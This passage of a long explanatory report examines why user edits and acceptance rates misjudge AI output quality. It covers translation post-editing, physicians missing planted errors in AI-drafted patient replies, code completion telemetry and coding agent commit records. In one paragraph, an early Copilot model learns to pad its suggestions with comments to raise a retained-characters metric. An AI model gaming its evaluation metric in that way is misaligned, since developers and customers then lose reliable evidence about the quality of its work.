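The error rates in these Finnish studies are out of date. The neural system, from 2016, translated "your Twitter username" with a phrase meaning "dressed in Twitter" and left part of one sentence in English. But people's habit of editing text that was already acceptable is not limited to those systems, since a 2026 study, discussed below, also found it with commercial neural systems.

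### How much depends on the editor

Koponen and Salmi's five students received the same draft, but their HTER scores ranged from 26 to 50. The student with the lowest score edited 89 words and accounted for more than half of the errors the five overlooked. The student with the highest score edited 169 words and made the most edits that were both unnecessary and wrong. In the larger follow-up, students spent 6 to 39 minutes on the text and used 113 to 3,347 keystrokes.

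Professionals also vary. For *DivEMT* (2022), Sarti, Bisazza and colleagues hired 18 professional translators, three for each of six languages, to work on the same short English documents from Wikipedia's sister projects. For each language, one translator translated a given document from scratch, another corrected a draft from Google Translate, and the third corrected a draft from mBART-50, a weaker, openly available model. All of them aimed for publishable quality.

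Sarti and colleagues found that translators working from Google's drafts left about 25% of sentences untouched in Dutch and Italian, but about 3% in Ukrainian and Vietnamese. Some of this difference probably reflects how well the system handles each language. But they also found large gaps between individual translators, and with only three per language, one heavy editor can shift the average substantially. They did not assess the quality of the final texts, so some of the untouched sentences may have contained errors that the translator missed.

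The two systems were easier to compare than the languages. The translators did not know that the drafts came from two sources, but they edited Google's less in all six languages. When the same people edit the output of both systems and one system is clearly better, edit rates can rank them correctly. The rule-based system in the Finnish study shows that the ranking can still be wrong if one system's style annoys editors more than the other's.

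The clearest evidence on differences between editors comes from Minder, Mestivier and Kübler (2026), in *Machine Translation and Post-Editing*. They asked two groups to correct French translations of English research abstracts about language technology. One group had 16 experts in that field, who were encouraged to work on their own publications. The other had four members, drawn from translators, linguists, and students and teachers of translation. The neural systems DeepL, Systran and the European Commission's eTranslation produced the translations.

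The translators' average HTER was 8.0, and the experts' was more than 10 points higher. Translators scored 7.1 and experts 13.8 on DeepL's drafts, compared with 10.6 and 24.4 on eTranslation's. Both groups edited DeepL's output least and eTranslation's most, which matches the researchers' own assessment of the drafts. However, the score depended more on who edited the draft than on which system produced it.

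The two groups mostly edited different texts, so the averages alone can't explain the gap. For a closer comparison, Minder and colleagues annotated 24 translated abstracts that both groups had edited. They recorded almost the same number of faulty passages for each group, 353 for the experts and 358 for the translators. The experts left 68 (19%) unchanged and the translators left 131 (37%), so their detection rates for individual errors, as defined in the previous section, were 81% and 63%. The experts also made 99 correct but unnecessary changes, compared with the translators' 49.

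The translators' low HTER therefore had two causes. They were better at leaving sound text alone, as their training recommends, and they missed more errors, probably because they knew less of the field's terminology. A developer with only the HTER scores could not tell these causes apart and might conclude that the translators had received better drafts.

The comparison has weaknesses. The experts may have been correcting accounts of their own research, which would make wrong terms much easier to spot, and four people are a very small group. All the errors rated as critical in the final texts came from one translator's version of one abstract. An automatic quality score would have done little to distinguish the groups, since it rose by less than one point out of 100 between draft and final text in both. The annotators gave the drafts of the shared abstracts an average of 62 out of 100, the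 translators' final texts 78 and the experts' 87.

### Professional translations as a baseline

If editors change text that was already right, a developer needs to know how much they would change in a good human translation. In two experiments, researchers tested this by giving editors human and machine translations without telling them which was which.

*What's the Difference Between Professional Human and Machine Translation?* (Fischer and Läubli, 2020) reports a study of ten in-house translators at an insurance company. Each received a German document with a translation in which half the segments came from a professional translator and half from a system trained partly on the company's own texts. The researchers told them that the whole translation was machine output and asked them to correct spelling and grammar but not style. The table shows the share of segments the translators edited.

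| Target language | Human translation | Machine translation |
|---|---|---|
| English | 13% | 25% |
| French | 28% | 38% |
| Italian | 27% | 20% |

In Italian, the editors changed the human translation more often than the machine's, although that difference could be due to chance. One editor complained that the machine had "overcorrected" a segment that a person had written. The figures partly reflect errors as well as taste, because the editors also flagged wrong terms in 5% to 11% of the human segments. Mixing human and machine segments also caused some inconsistencies, such as two French terms for "sole proprietorship" in one document. Still, the figures give developers a baseline. If users edit 25% of a system's segments, that may be no more than they would edit in a paid professional's work.

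*Neural Machine Translation Quality and Post-Editing Performance* (Zouhar, Tamchyna and colleagues, 2021) describes the other experiment, which had two rounds. In the first, 15 professionals edited Czech translations of English news, legal and technical texts. The translations came from 13 machine systems and one human source, and some passages had no translation. The researchers scored how similar each text was before and after editing, with 1 meaning identical. The human translation scored 0.90 and the machine translations averaged 0.75, so the professionals changed even the human translation, though much less than the machine ones.

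In the second round, 17 reviewers checked the edited texts. The researchers also slipped in the human translation and one system's output, both unedited. The reviewers' instructions were to fix only true errors and mark how serious each one was. They changed the raw machine translation less than the human one, with similarity scores of 0.92 and 0.87, but marked worse errors in it, with severity averaging 0.83 per sentence compared with 0.59. A developer relying on edit rates would expect the translation with fewer changes to have the less serious errors.

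Expectations may have affected how much the reviewers changed. When first-round editors worked on the same machine system's output, the similarity score was 0.80, so they changed considerably more of it than the reviewers did. Zouhar and colleagues included the unedited texts partly to test for this effect. First-round editors probably expected raw output with plenty to fix, while reviewers expected text that a colleague had already corrected. The two rounds involved different people with different instructions, so the experiment can't isolate the cause, but it suggests that users may change less of a bad draft when they expect a good one.

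### Marking likely errors

Software can also try to direct editors to errors by highlighting doubtful words. Sarti, Zouhar and colleagues (2025), in *QE4PE*, studied this with 42 professional translators working from English into Italian or Dutch. In the main task, 24 of them corrected machine translations of medical abstracts and social media posts in four groups. One group saw no highlights, one saw highlights from a model trained to find translation errors, one saw highlights on words for which the translation system had high uncertainty, and one saw highlights based on edits that three other professionals had made to the same texts.

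The fourth group did not do much better than the rest, which suggests that editors need more than accurate highlights. The human-based and automatic highlights differed only modestly in their effects, and how well highlighting worked depended on the language, the type of text and the editor's usual speed. No type of highlighting made editors consistently faster. On medical texts, two thirds of the translators were slower with highlights than they were later without them, and some took twice as long. On social media posts, two thirds were faster with highlights.

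So highlighting is not a dependable way to make users find more errors. It could also complicate the developer's records, because if highlights steer editors towards certain words, the edit log partly reflects where the highlighting software predicted errors.

The method behind the human-based highlights may be more useful for estimating error rates. Sarti and colleagues marked a passage as a minor error if two of the three earlier editors had changed it and as a major error if all three had, reasoning that several people are more likely to notice a serious error. Agreement between editors helps to distinguish corrections of errors from changes made out of personal preference. In the 2019 Finnish study, only one of the 33 students replaced the word for "how" with a synonym, which was clearly a personal preference.

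Agreement among editors does not prove them right, though. Many of the Finnish students deleted the same harmless pronouns, and most editors will miss errors that are hard to see. Everyday products also rarely allow this check, because each draft usually has only one user.

### Conditions that everyday users do not share

Keystroke-logged experiments can show how many of the changes in a final text were repairs, how many errors the editor missed and how much two editors differ on the same draft. They cannot measure the reporting rate, because the researchers automatically receive every correction and no participant has to decide whether an error is worth reporting.

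The participants also know that they are being recorded, and they must work where their edits can be recorded. The DivEMT translators had to do all their editing in the research software. After the warm-up, the researchers replaced two translators into Italian whose logs showed heavy copying and pasting. They would therefore have dropped users who correct a draft in a separate program, where the developer never sees their edits.

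Most participants were professionals or trained students who were told to check every sentence. A clerk with forty letters to send may read less carefully, so detection rates in these experiments are probably higher than in ordinary office use. But some conditions made errors harder to catch. The Finnish students, for example, could not check terms in a dictionary or look anything else up.

The count of missed errors is uncertain. In most of these studies, assessors found the errors by reading the texts, as the editors had, and they could overlook some too. In *QE4PE*, however, the researchers planted 13 errors in the drafts, such as a reversed statement or a changed number, so for those they knew what a careful editor should have found.

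## Experiments in which the errors are known in advance

Researchers can measure the detection rate directly by planting errors, as Sarti and colleagues did in their highlighting experiment. The groups that saw highlights corrected 16% to 20% more of the planted errors than the group that saw none. Most translators said the highlights had not helped them find errors they would otherwise have missed, and overall quality scores differed little between the groups. Without the planted errors, the researchers would probably have overlooked the improvement.

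A developer who knows the detection rate can also calculate the true error rate from the errors users corrected. In the earlier example of 1,000 drafts, dividing the 7% that users repaired by the detection rate of 70% gives the true rate of 10%. The calculation works only if the planted errors are about as easy to notice as the model's own.

### Physicians who edited AI-drafted replies

Many American patients message their doctors through an online portal, and some health systems use AI to draft the replies. In April 2025, Biro and colleagues published an experiment on these drafts in *npj Digital Medicine*. According to PcMED Project's *Do Physicians Correctly Identify Errors in AI Generated Responses*, 20 primary care physicians each received 18 patient messages with AI-generated replies, which they could edit before "sending". Four of the replies contained errors.

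On average, the physicians missed two thirds of the faulty drafts. At least 13 of the 20 missed each error, and only one physician corrected all four. Medical Economics' *Pros and cons of AI patient portal messages* lists the errors. One draft misspelled the name of a medicine, and another gave outdated advice on COVID-19 vaccination. The third failed to recognize urgent signs of a possible blood clot, and the fourth mistook a child's diabetic ketoacidosis, a life-threatening complication of diabetes, for a stomach bug. Depending on the error, 35% to 45% of the physicians sent the faulty draft unedited.

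In a survey after the task, 95% of the physicians called the drafts helpful, 90% said they trusted the AI's performance and 75% believed the drafts were safe to use. A developer relying on such a survey would have seen high ratings from physicians who had just missed most of the errors.

Some drafts that physicians edited also still contained the error. The 20 physicians handled 80 faulty drafts in total and left the error in about 53. They sent 28 to 36 of those unedited, so in roughly 17 to 25 cases they changed something else and missed the error. A developer that counted every edited faulty draft as a repair would have been wrong about 40% to 50% of the time.

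AI training may not solve the problem. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a 2025 randomized trial with 44 physicians in Pakistan, all of whom had completed a 20-hour course that included how to evaluate AI output critically. They diagnosed six written cases and could consult advice from ChatGPT-4o. For half of the physicians, the advice on three of the cases contained deliberate errors. Diagnostic accuracy averaged 84.9% with the unaltered advice and 73.3% with the flawed advice, a gap of 14 points after statistical adjustment. These averages include the three cases in which both groups received sound advice. If the two groups did equally well on those, accuracy on the other three was about 28 points lower with the flawed advice.

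Experience gives some protection against wrong suggestions. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI's effects on clinical reasoning, describes a study by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated mammograms with suggestions they believed came from an AI product. When the suggestion was wrong, the share of correct ratings fell from 79.7% to 19.8% among inexperienced radiologists and from 82.3% to 45.5% among very experienced ones.

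### An unedited draft as evidence

An unedited draft may still contain errors, so how much developers can infer from a missing edit depends on how often users leave faulty drafts unedited compared with sound ones.

Suppose that 10% of drafts are faulty and that users send 40% of the faulty ones unedited, about the same share as in the physicians' experiment. They also send 60% of sound drafts unedited and change the rest for taste. Out of 1,000 drafts, users would send 40 faulty and 540 sound ones unedited, so an unedited draft would have about a 7% chance of being faulty, compared with 10% for drafts overall. Even if users never edited a sound draft, 40 of the 940 unedited drafts would be faulty, or about 4%. If users sent only 40% of sound drafts unedited, 10% of unedited drafts would be faulty, the same rate as for all drafts, and the developer would learn nothing from the absence of an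 edit.

This is a problem for training as well as measurement. An edit log like the one Misra and colleagues describe would have scored 28 to 36 of the 80 faulty replies to patients as perfect, because the physicians left them unchanged.

### Wrong suggestions in code completion

Programmers who use code completion often have to decide quickly whether to accept a suggestion. Hutchison, Patel and colleagues (2026), in *To Tab or Not to Tab*, studied these decisions with 55 students in a first-year programming course. The students had an hour to solve a standard exercise with Clover, a tool that suggests one line of code at a time. Without telling them, the researchers had Clover occasionally suggest a line that did not fit what the student was doing, such as one that reduced a counter when the student needed to increase it. They called these suggestions attention checks, and a student who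 accepted one failed the check.

Clover's log distinguishes several responses that a simple acceptance count could combine. The table gives the average number per student.

| Logged response | Definition | Average |
|---|---|---|
| Tab accept | Pressing Tab and making no immediate change | 17.1 |
| Slow accept | Typing out the suggestion by hand | 1.3 |
| Accept then modify | Pressing Tab and immediately editing part of the line | 17.7 |
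| Accept then delete | Pressing Tab and immediately deleting the line | 0.6 |
| Ignore | Doing something else | 36.3 |

On these averages, students immediately changed or deleted about half of the suggestions they accepted with Tab. A product that counted every press of Tab as a success would have recorded about 35 successes per student, although only 17 of those suggestions remained unchanged even for a moment. Students differed widely, however, and a few heavy users of Tab probably account for much of the total.

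The best predictor of failing attention checks was the share of all suggestions that a student accepted with Tab and left unchanged. The rank correlation was 0.73, where 1 would mean that both measures ranked the students identically. Part of this correlation follows from the definitions, because students fail a check by accepting a suggestion. Students who looked at suggestions for longer before acting tended to fail fewer checks, but the correlation was weak (−0.26). Those who ran their code more often tended to fail more, possibly because some accepted suggestions quickly and relied on running the program to find mistakes.

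The checks are also an imperfect measure of detection. A student who ignored a wrong line without reading it passed, while one who accepted it and repaired it five minutes later failed. Hutchison and colleagues did not analyse these repairs. Students who passed more checks did only slightly better on the exercise, so accepting a wrong line may often not have ruined the final program.

### Defects that pass the tests

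Coding agents write whole functions instead of single lines, and the user then has to judge the finished work. Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026), in *Looks Fine to Me*, gave 36 people six short programming tasks each and an agent to do them. The agent's code was correct in two tasks, failed the automatic tests because of a defect in two, and had a silent defect in the other two, which broke a less obvious requirement but passed the tests. Participants had been told that the tests covered only basic functions, and they could read the code, run it with their own examples or question the agent.

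Participants fixed 28 of the 71 silent defects with a usable result, or 39%. They may have detected slightly more, since someone could notice a defect and fail to repair it. In 34 of the 43 failures, the participant rated their confidence in the solution at 4 or 5 out of 5. Confidence was only slightly higher when they had fixed the defect, so asking users how sure they were would not have helped a developer find the faulty code.

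Participants spent an average of 10.8 minutes on tasks where they fixed the silent defect and 5.8 minutes on tasks where they did not, though the repair itself takes time. They were not typing for 62% of the time on the tasks where they fixed it, compared with 43% on the others, perhaps because they were reading or thinking. Developers whose telemetry measures engagement by typing could therefore mistake careful users for inactive ones.

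Seeing the agent fail may have briefly made people more alert. Participants fixed 12 of 24 silent defects that came immediately after a task with failing tests, but only 1 of 11 when a task with correct code came in between. Those numbers are small, and overall, participants did no better on silent defects after a visible failure than before one. If the pattern is real, users will become less watchful as obvious failures become rarer, as in the earlier hypothetical case where a better model left just as many errors in the final texts.

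### Experienced developers working on their own projects

Students and laboratory volunteers may check code less carefully than people who have to maintain it. In *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (2025), Becker, Rush and colleagues at METR, an organization that evaluates AI systems, followed 16 developers through 246 real tasks on software projects to which they had contributed for an average of five years. The researchers randomly decided whether the developer could use AI on each task. Tasks took 19% longer when AI was allowed.

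The developers accepted less than 44% of the code that Cursor, their main AI tool, generated. When they rejected it, some tried another prompt and others gave up and reverted the changes. One spent at least an hour trying to solve a problem with AI before doing the work by hand.

Accepted code needed further work too. All the developers reported having to modify AI-generated code, 56% said they often had to make major changes, and 75% said they read every line. In screen recordings of 44 tasks, they spent about 9% of their time reviewing and cleaning up AI output. The trial did not measure what share of the accepted lines they changed, and some changes adapted code to a project's style rather than fixing a fault.

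Becker and colleagues could not calculate a detection rate because they did not seed errors. Their developers probably caught more errors than the laboratory participants did, since they knew their projects well and expected strict review by colleagues. The acceptance and clean-up figures also come from work with early-2025 tools. METR (2026) began a new experiment with later tools but considers its productivity results unreliable, mainly because more developers declined to take part if they would have to work without AI.

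### Planted errors and ordinary work

Planted errors may be easier or harder to notice than a model's own. In *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance*, Chanda, Wies and colleagues (2026) tested 46 physicians with a model's own mistakes. The physicians answered questions about skin conditions, saw the AI's answer with its cited sources and could then change theirs. In 48 cases, the physician was initially right and the AI was wrong. The physician kept the right answer in 31 of those cases (65%).

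That is about twice the detection rate in the experiment on patient messages, but these physicians had already worked out the correct answer, which people rarely do before editing a draft. They were also much less likely to keep their own answer when they thought at least one cited source supported the AI's wrong one (8 of 23 cases, compared with 23 of 25 when they saw no support). A planted error without convincing evidence may therefore be easier to catch than a real one.

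Errors that nobody planted also survive human review in other professions. Liu, Stammbach and Henderson (2026), in *Who Checks the Citations?*, found more than 1,000 court filings with fabricated citations. That count doesn't give a detection rate because it leaves out fabrications that lawyers removed before filing. The researchers also inserted errors into 1,300 excerpts from legal briefs, but to test AI checkers, not lawyers. *The Role of Human Creativity in the Presence of AI Creativity Tools* (2025) describes journalists, including professionals, who filmed videos from AI-written scripts without fixing obvious errors such as made-up phrases.

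Another objection is that experiments contain too many errors. Errors appeared in 22% of the replies to patients, 30% of the later mammogram suggestions and half of the cases in the Pakistani trial. People tend to miss a larger share of targets when targets are rarer, as participants did in the labelling experiments in *Managing Cognitive Bias in Human Labeling Operations for Rare-Event AI* (2026). In one version, where 10% of items were targets, individuals missed more than half of them, and combining more people's judgements did not reduce the share missed. If editing works the same way, experiments with many planted errors overstate the share of errors that people catch at work.

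Artificial tasks could have the opposite effect, since no real patient suffers if a participant is careless. *A scoping review of studies on secure messaging through patient portals* reports that in live trials of AI-drafted replies, clinicians used few of the drafts and nearly always needed to edit the ones they used. They were less passive than the physicians in the experiment, but we can't tell from the number of edits how many errors they caught.

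The samples are also small. When 13 of 20 physicians miss an error, the 95% confidence interval for the share of all such physicians who would miss it runs from about 43% to 82%. More participants would narrow that range, but the results also depend on the choice of errors. In the experiment with coding agents, participants fixed 75% of the silent defects in one task and 8% in another, so a different selection of tasks could have produced a very different average.

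A developer therefore can't use a detection rate from one of these studies to convert its own edit log into a true error rate. It would need to plant errors like those its own model makes and test its own users, perhaps inside the product, as one maker of software for drafting police reports has done. The planted errors would have to be rare to keep users from becoming unusually alert. At one in every 100 drafts, the developer would need 10,000 drafts to test 100 errors, and it would have to remove any that users missed before the text reached anyone else.

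## Acceptance rates in code completion

Planting errors takes effort, and most makers of coding tools rely on data they already have. A code completion tool logs its suggestions and how the programmer responds. The log comes from real work instead of an experiment, but it covers at most the first few minutes after each suggestion.

### What a completion tool logs

In the editor VS Code, Copilot's suggestions appear as grey text at the cursor. VS Code's *Open Source AI Editor* (2025) describes what happens before one appears. The software first checks whether the programmer is typing out an earlier suggestion and, if so, keeps showing it. Otherwise it looks for a stored suggestion to reuse, and then for a request that is still running. If it finds neither, it sends the surrounding code to the model, tidies the output, and decides whether to show one line or several.

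*Productivity Assessment of Neural Code Completion* (Ziegler, Kalliamvakou and colleagues, 2022) lists the events that GitHub recorded for Copilot. An "opportunity" occurs when the software determines that a suggestion might be appropriate. The suggestion may then be "shown" and "accepted", usually when the programmer presses Tab. To measure persistence, the software checked whether accepted text was still in the file after 30, 120, 300 and 600 seconds. It counted a suggestion as "unchanged" if every character remained, and as "mostly unchanged" if the edit distance was under 33%. Edit distance is the smallest number of character insertions, deletions and replacements needed to turn one text into the other.

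The table gives averages for 2,047 users over four weeks in early 2022.

| Event | Average per user | Share of accepted suggestions |
|---|---|---|
| Opportunity | 13,085 | |
| Shown | 1,872 | |
| Accepted | 504 | 100% |
| Mostly unchanged after 30 seconds | 434 | 86% |
| Unchanged after 30 seconds | 329 | 65% |
| Mostly unchanged after 10 minutes | 382 | 76% |
| Unchanged after 10 minutes | 241 | 48% |

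The acceptance rate, the share of shown suggestions that users accepted, was 27%. Ten minutes after accepting them, users had deleted or substantially rewritten about a quarter of these suggestions and lightly edited about another quarter.

Those lighter changes can include repairs like the one-character loop fix described earlier. The average accepted suggestion was 53 characters long, so a one-character repair gives an edit distance of about 2%. The programmer could replace 17 of those characters and the suggestion would still count as mostly unchanged.

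Other repairs don't show up even in the stricter measure. The programmer may find the fault an hour later, when a test fails, or may leave the suggested line alone and fix the problem elsewhere in the program. In both cases, the log shows that the suggestion was kept unchanged. The tool's developer may still receive the corrected code, because the tool sends the surrounding code with its next request, but the original suggestion still counts as accepted. Ziegler and colleagues compare this process to a conversation in which the programmer's changes become part of the next message.

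Simpler logs record whether a programmer accepted a suggestion, but not what happened to it afterwards. *When to Show a Suggestion?* (Mozannar, Bansal and colleagues, 2023) used Copilot records from 535 programmers at Microsoft. Each entry held a time, an action (shown, accepted or rejected), the code sent to the model and the suggestion. A programmer could reject a suggestion by continuing to type.

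These entries don't record what the programmer was doing in between, such as reading documentation or thinking about the next step. To see how much this matters, the researchers used a smaller study in which 21 programmers looked back at 1,096 suggestions and labelled what they had been doing at the time. A model predicted acceptance correctly 62% of the time from the log alone, and 84% of the time when the programmers' labels were added. Acceptance therefore depends heavily on what the programmer is doing as well as on the suggestion.

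### How acceptance rate became a standard metric

Developers started counting acceptances partly because their own tests had been a poor guide to everyday use. Ziegler and colleagues cite a Microsoft tool that suggested which function to call. The right function was among its top five suggestions 90% of the time in offline tests, but only 70% of the time in real use. The developers of another early tool reported an acceptance rate of 10%, which they called the "click-through rate", and some developers reported how many suggestions each user accepted per day. These developers assumed that a tool was more useful if people accepted more of its output.

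Ziegler and colleagues at GitHub tested that assumption by emailing a survey to 17,420 users of Copilot's free preview. The table above covers the 2,047 users whose answers the researchers could match to usage data. These users rated their agreement with 12 statements, such as "I complete tasks faster when using GitHub Copilot", and the researchers averaged the ratings into a score for perceived productivity.

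Acceptance rate had the highest correlation with this score of all the usage measures, but at 0.24 the correlation was weak and accounted for about 6% of the variation between users. The correlation was at most 0.07 for the share of accepted suggestions that persisted, and zero for the share unchanged after ten minutes.

Users who changed most of what they accepted felt about as productive as those who changed little. Ziegler and colleagues suggest that a rough template to adapt can help more than a correct but obvious line. This is plausible, but it means that a developer who asks users how productive they feel may not learn that the tool's suggestions need a lot of repair.

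The study can't show whether the accepted code was correct, because nobody tested or reviewed it. The persistence figures can't show this either, since users miss errors and also change correct code. The study compared only users of a single model, so it can't show that a model with a higher acceptance rate makes people more productive.

The acceptance rate could also change while the model stayed the same. American users accepted 21.2% of suggestions during working hours, 23% on weekday evenings and nights, and 23.5% at weekends. The hour itself made little difference once the researchers controlled for people's habits. Individuals accepted fewer suggestions when they worked outside their usual times, and those who mostly worked office hours accepted fewer in general. The rate also varied between programming languages, so a company's rate may change when its staff switch languages, even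 if the suggestions are no better or worse.

### The case for acceptance rate

Acceptance rate takes almost no effort to collect, since the tool has to register the key press anyway, and it is available immediately. Measuring persistence requires checking the file again and deciding how long to wait. Ziegler and colleagues point out that accepted text eventually becomes an ordinary part of the program, and later changes to it may have nothing to do with the tool.

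Acceptance rate has been recommended for comparing small changes to a model, though not as the only measure of quality. If a developer randomly assigns users to an old and a new version, differences in language, habits and working hours should even out. A higher rate then means that users found more of the new version's suggestions worth taking. It does not necessarily mean fewer errors, because people accept suggestions after a brief look. A version that made subtle mistakes instead of obvious ones could also have a higher rate.

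The acceptance rate can also understate a tool's usefulness. *A Transformer-Based Approach for Smart Invocation of Automatic Code Completion* (de Moor, van Deursen and Izadi, 2024) notes that a suggestion with the wrong arguments may still remind the programmer of the right function's name. The programmer then types the call by hand, and the tool records a rejection.

### Accepted suggestions that users later discarded

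The clearest measurement of the gap between accepting a suggestion and keeping it comes from Red Hat's Ansible Lightspeed. Ansible is a language for automating IT work, such as setting up servers. The user describes a task in a line of plain English, and the tool suggests the code, usually about six lines. The code names a module, a ready-made component that performs the action, and gives its settings as key-value pairs.

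*Insights from the Usage of the Ansible Lightspeed Code Completion Service* (Sahoo, Pujar and colleagues, 2024) analyses 13 months of data from 3,910 people who used the tool on more than one day. These users received 62,099 suggestions and accepted 40,938, or 65.9%. The paper then compares the accepted suggestions with what the users' files later contained.

| After acceptance | Suggestions | Share of accepted |
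|---|---|---|
| No edits | 24,811 | 60.6% |
| Less than half edited, same module | 5,672 | 13.9% |
| Less than half edited, module changed | 306 | 0.7% |
| Half or more edited | 2,713 | 6.6% |
| Deleted | 7,436 | 18.2% |

Sahoo and colleagues propose a measure called strong acceptance, which includes only the first two rows. Users strongly accepted 49.1% of all suggestions, compared with an ordinary acceptance rate of 65.9%, so about a quarter of accepted suggestions were not strongly accepted. Users deleted or substantially rewrote a similar share of accepted Copilot suggestions within ten minutes, although the two studies used different thresholds.

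When users did not keep accepted code as it was, they usually deleted it, and the researchers could not tell why. Some may have found the grey text hard to read and accepted it to get a better look. Others may have been trying out different descriptions of the task and discarding the results. Either way, pressing Tab did not mean that they approved of the code. The first-year students who used Clover also changed or deleted many lines right after accepting them.

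The 50% threshold hides small repairs. For example, an administrator asks for a task that deletes a former employee's account, and the suggestion contains the setting "state: present", which ensures the account exists. The administrator changes "present" to "absent". That edit reverses what the code does, but it changes only one word in about six lines and keeps the same module, so the suggestion counts as strongly accepted.

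Most of the light edits changed only values, such as names and numbers. Many of these values were probably details the model had no way of knowing, like the name of a particular server, but the edit record doesn't separate missing details from wrong settings. If the developer treated every light edit as a failure, the share of suggestions counted as successful would fall from 49% to 40%.

The rule about modules can also cause the opposite error, because strong acceptance counts a suggestion as rejected even when the user changed the module only out of preference. Users changed the module in 1,710 accepted suggestions. In 346 of those, they replaced its full name with a shorter form of the same name, which was a matter of preference. In another 336, they switched to a module with a similar function, which may also have been a matter of preference.

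The edit record contained far more information about rejected code than users' complaints did. Only 605 of the tool's 10,696 users left a rating and a comment. About two thirds of the negative comments came from people who could not get the tool to work, and 16%, a few dozen at most, concerned poor suggestions. The returning users alone had deleted or heavily edited more than 10,000 suggestions after accepting them.

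### What happens when developers optimize for acceptance

A developer can raise its acceptance rate without improving the model by hiding suggestions that users would probably reject. Mozannar and colleagues trained a filter to do this and tested it on past records. At one setting, the filter would have hidden 52.9% of suggestions, and users had rejected 91.3% of those.

Users had accepted 225 of 1,000 suggestions. The filter would hide 529, including 46 that users had accepted, leaving 179 acceptances among the remaining 471. The acceptance rate would rise from 22.5% to 38%, although the model would be no better at writing code. The paper gives the new rate as 45.6%, which the researchers expected to be too high, but its own figures imply 38%. Fewer interruptions may well help programmers, and GitHub has adopted a simple version of the filter.

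Choosing suggestions by their chance of acceptance also favours short ones. If each line of a five-line suggestion has a 90% chance of being right, independently of the others, the whole suggestion has only a 59% chance. A tool that offers only the first line will get more acceptances but write less of the code.

Mozannar and colleagues looked for this effect using 164 Python problems with known solutions. They cut each correct solution off at every possible point and used a model trained on Copilot's records to predict which version a programmer would be most likely to accept. Ideally, the complete solution would have ranked highest. When the model was given the problem description and at least one line of the solution, the top-ranked version ended within the first fifth of the solution in more than 60 of the problems. In at least 40, it was only the first token, such as "return".

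This was an offline test, so no programmer used the shortened suggestions. When the model had only the problem description, its choices showed no clear preference for short versions. The researchers also caution that the model was trained only on Copilot's own suggestions, which may already have been short. They describe the result as "some evidence" of a bias.

According to GitHub's *The road to better completions*, the company originally optimized Copilot for acceptance rate, but later realized that this could favour many short, simple suggestions. It now also tracks "accepted and retained characters", meaning suggested text that stays in the code. A newer model increased that measure by 20% and the acceptance rate by 12%. Neither figure shows how much accepted text users remove.

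Under the new approach, an early version of the model learned to pad its suggestions with comments, so GitHub added a penalty for unnecessary ones. Before release, the company also inserts suggestions into existing projects and checks whether the code still builds and passes its tests. This measures the model's output before any user has corrected it, but only on code that GitHub has chosen and only for faults that the tests can catch.

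de Moor, Hrynevich and colleagues (2026), in *Control Models for In-IDE Code Completion*, report results from live trials of filters at JetBrains, which makes code editors. They used three main metrics:

- The ratio of completed code is the number of characters that the completion tool inserted, divided by all the characters written.
- The accept rate is the share of shown suggestions that the programmer accepted with Tab.
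- The cancel rate is the share that the programmer actively dismissed by pressing Escape, clicking the mouse or moving the cursor. It leaves out suggestions that the programmer ignored by typing on.

In trials with Java, Python and Kotlin, hiding unpromising suggestions raised the accept rate by 33% to 48% relative to the unfiltered version. The share of code written by the tool fell by 10% to 14%, but these falls were not statistically significant in trials of 157 to 278 users each. A larger trial, with about 3,500 users, tested a model that decides when to request a suggestion. The accept rate rose by 2.7% and the share of code written by the tool fell by 2.4%, and both changes were statistically significant. Programmers can therefore accept a larger share of the suggestions they see while the tool writes less of their code.

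None of the three metrics measures later repairs. If a programmer accepts 50 characters, deletes them and types a correct version, those 50 characters still count as code the tool completed. De Moor and colleagues acknowledge that their metrics mainly reflect how productive developers feel. They cite the METR trial described earlier, in which experienced developers took longer with AI, as a reason to measure effects over a longer period.

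### What customers see in 2026

Companies that buy coding tools also receive mostly acceptance figures. GitHub's *Copilot metrics is now generally available* (2026) announced the full release of its customer dashboards in February. None of the metrics GitHub lists for the dashboards shows how much accepted code users later changed or removed, even though GitHub uses retained characters to evaluate its own models.

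Other vendors define acceptance in similar ways. AWS, Amazon's cloud business, calculates the rate for Amazon Q by dividing accepted suggestions by generated suggestions. JetBrains gives customers an acceptance rate based on lines of code and describes it as indicating the "general quality, relevance, and trust" in the suggestions. Anthropic reports the number of accepted lines and the share of suggestions accepted for Claude Code. In July 2025, Anthropic stated in its documentation that the line count did not track later deletions.

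Some dashboards also track code after a programmer accepts it. JetBrains reports the share of committed lines that AI wrote, and Anthropic counts the lines written with Claude Code's help that reach a pull request (a proposed change to a project). Cursor's *Usage Analytics* describes a similar measure, the AI share of committed code. Cursor stores a signature for each line the AI writes and looks for matching lines in the same programmer's later commits.

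These measures come closer to showing what users kept, but they don't count errors. If a programmer corrects a line, its signature may no longer match, and the AI share falls. Cursor warns that a formatting program can have the same effect by changing the line's layout. The AI share also falls when programmers write more code by hand.

Acceptance rates also cover less of the work as programmers turn to agents. GitHub's *Lines of Code metrics* explains that Copilot's agent often edits several files in turn without waiting for the user to accept each change. In GitHub's sample report, the agent adds 2,342 lines and deletes 947, but the acceptance count is zero. A customer would have to look at the project's later commits to find out how many of those lines lasted.

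## Repository and session records of coding agents

Researchers have begun to track what happens to agents' code in later commits. Their results differ widely, partly because each kind of record covers a different stage of the code's history.

### What each record covers

Suppose an agent writes the faulty loop from the earlier example, which runs one step too far. Before committing the code, the programmer can change the wrong character by hand or tell the agent to fix the loop. The programmer then submits the work as a pull request, and colleagues can comment on it or add commits before someone merges it into the main version of the project. If the error is still there after the merge, someone can fix it in a later commit or undo the whole change with a revert.

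| Record | Repairs it shows | Repairs it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Session log alone | Those the user asked the agent to make | Those the user made by hand |
| Session log joined to commits | Both of these, up to the commit | Anything after the commit |
| Pull request | Changes between submission and merge | Anything the programmer fixed before submitting |
| Project history after the merge | Later edits and reverts | Everything before the merge |

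Pull requests on open-source projects are public, so researchers can collect thousands of them. But a pull request begins with the version the programmer submitted. If the programmer had already fixed an error in the agent's code, the request contains only the corrected code, which may be labeled as entirely the agent's work. To detect the fix, a researcher needs the agent's draft, the committed file and a record of who wrote each line.

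### Which lines reach the commit

*SWE-chat* (Baumann, Padmakumar and colleagues, 2026) is a collection of sessions between programmers and coding agents. The programmers had chosen to install a logging tool from the company Entire. The tool stores each session alongside the code in a public repository. The September 2026 version contains almost 18,000 sessions from 707 repositories.

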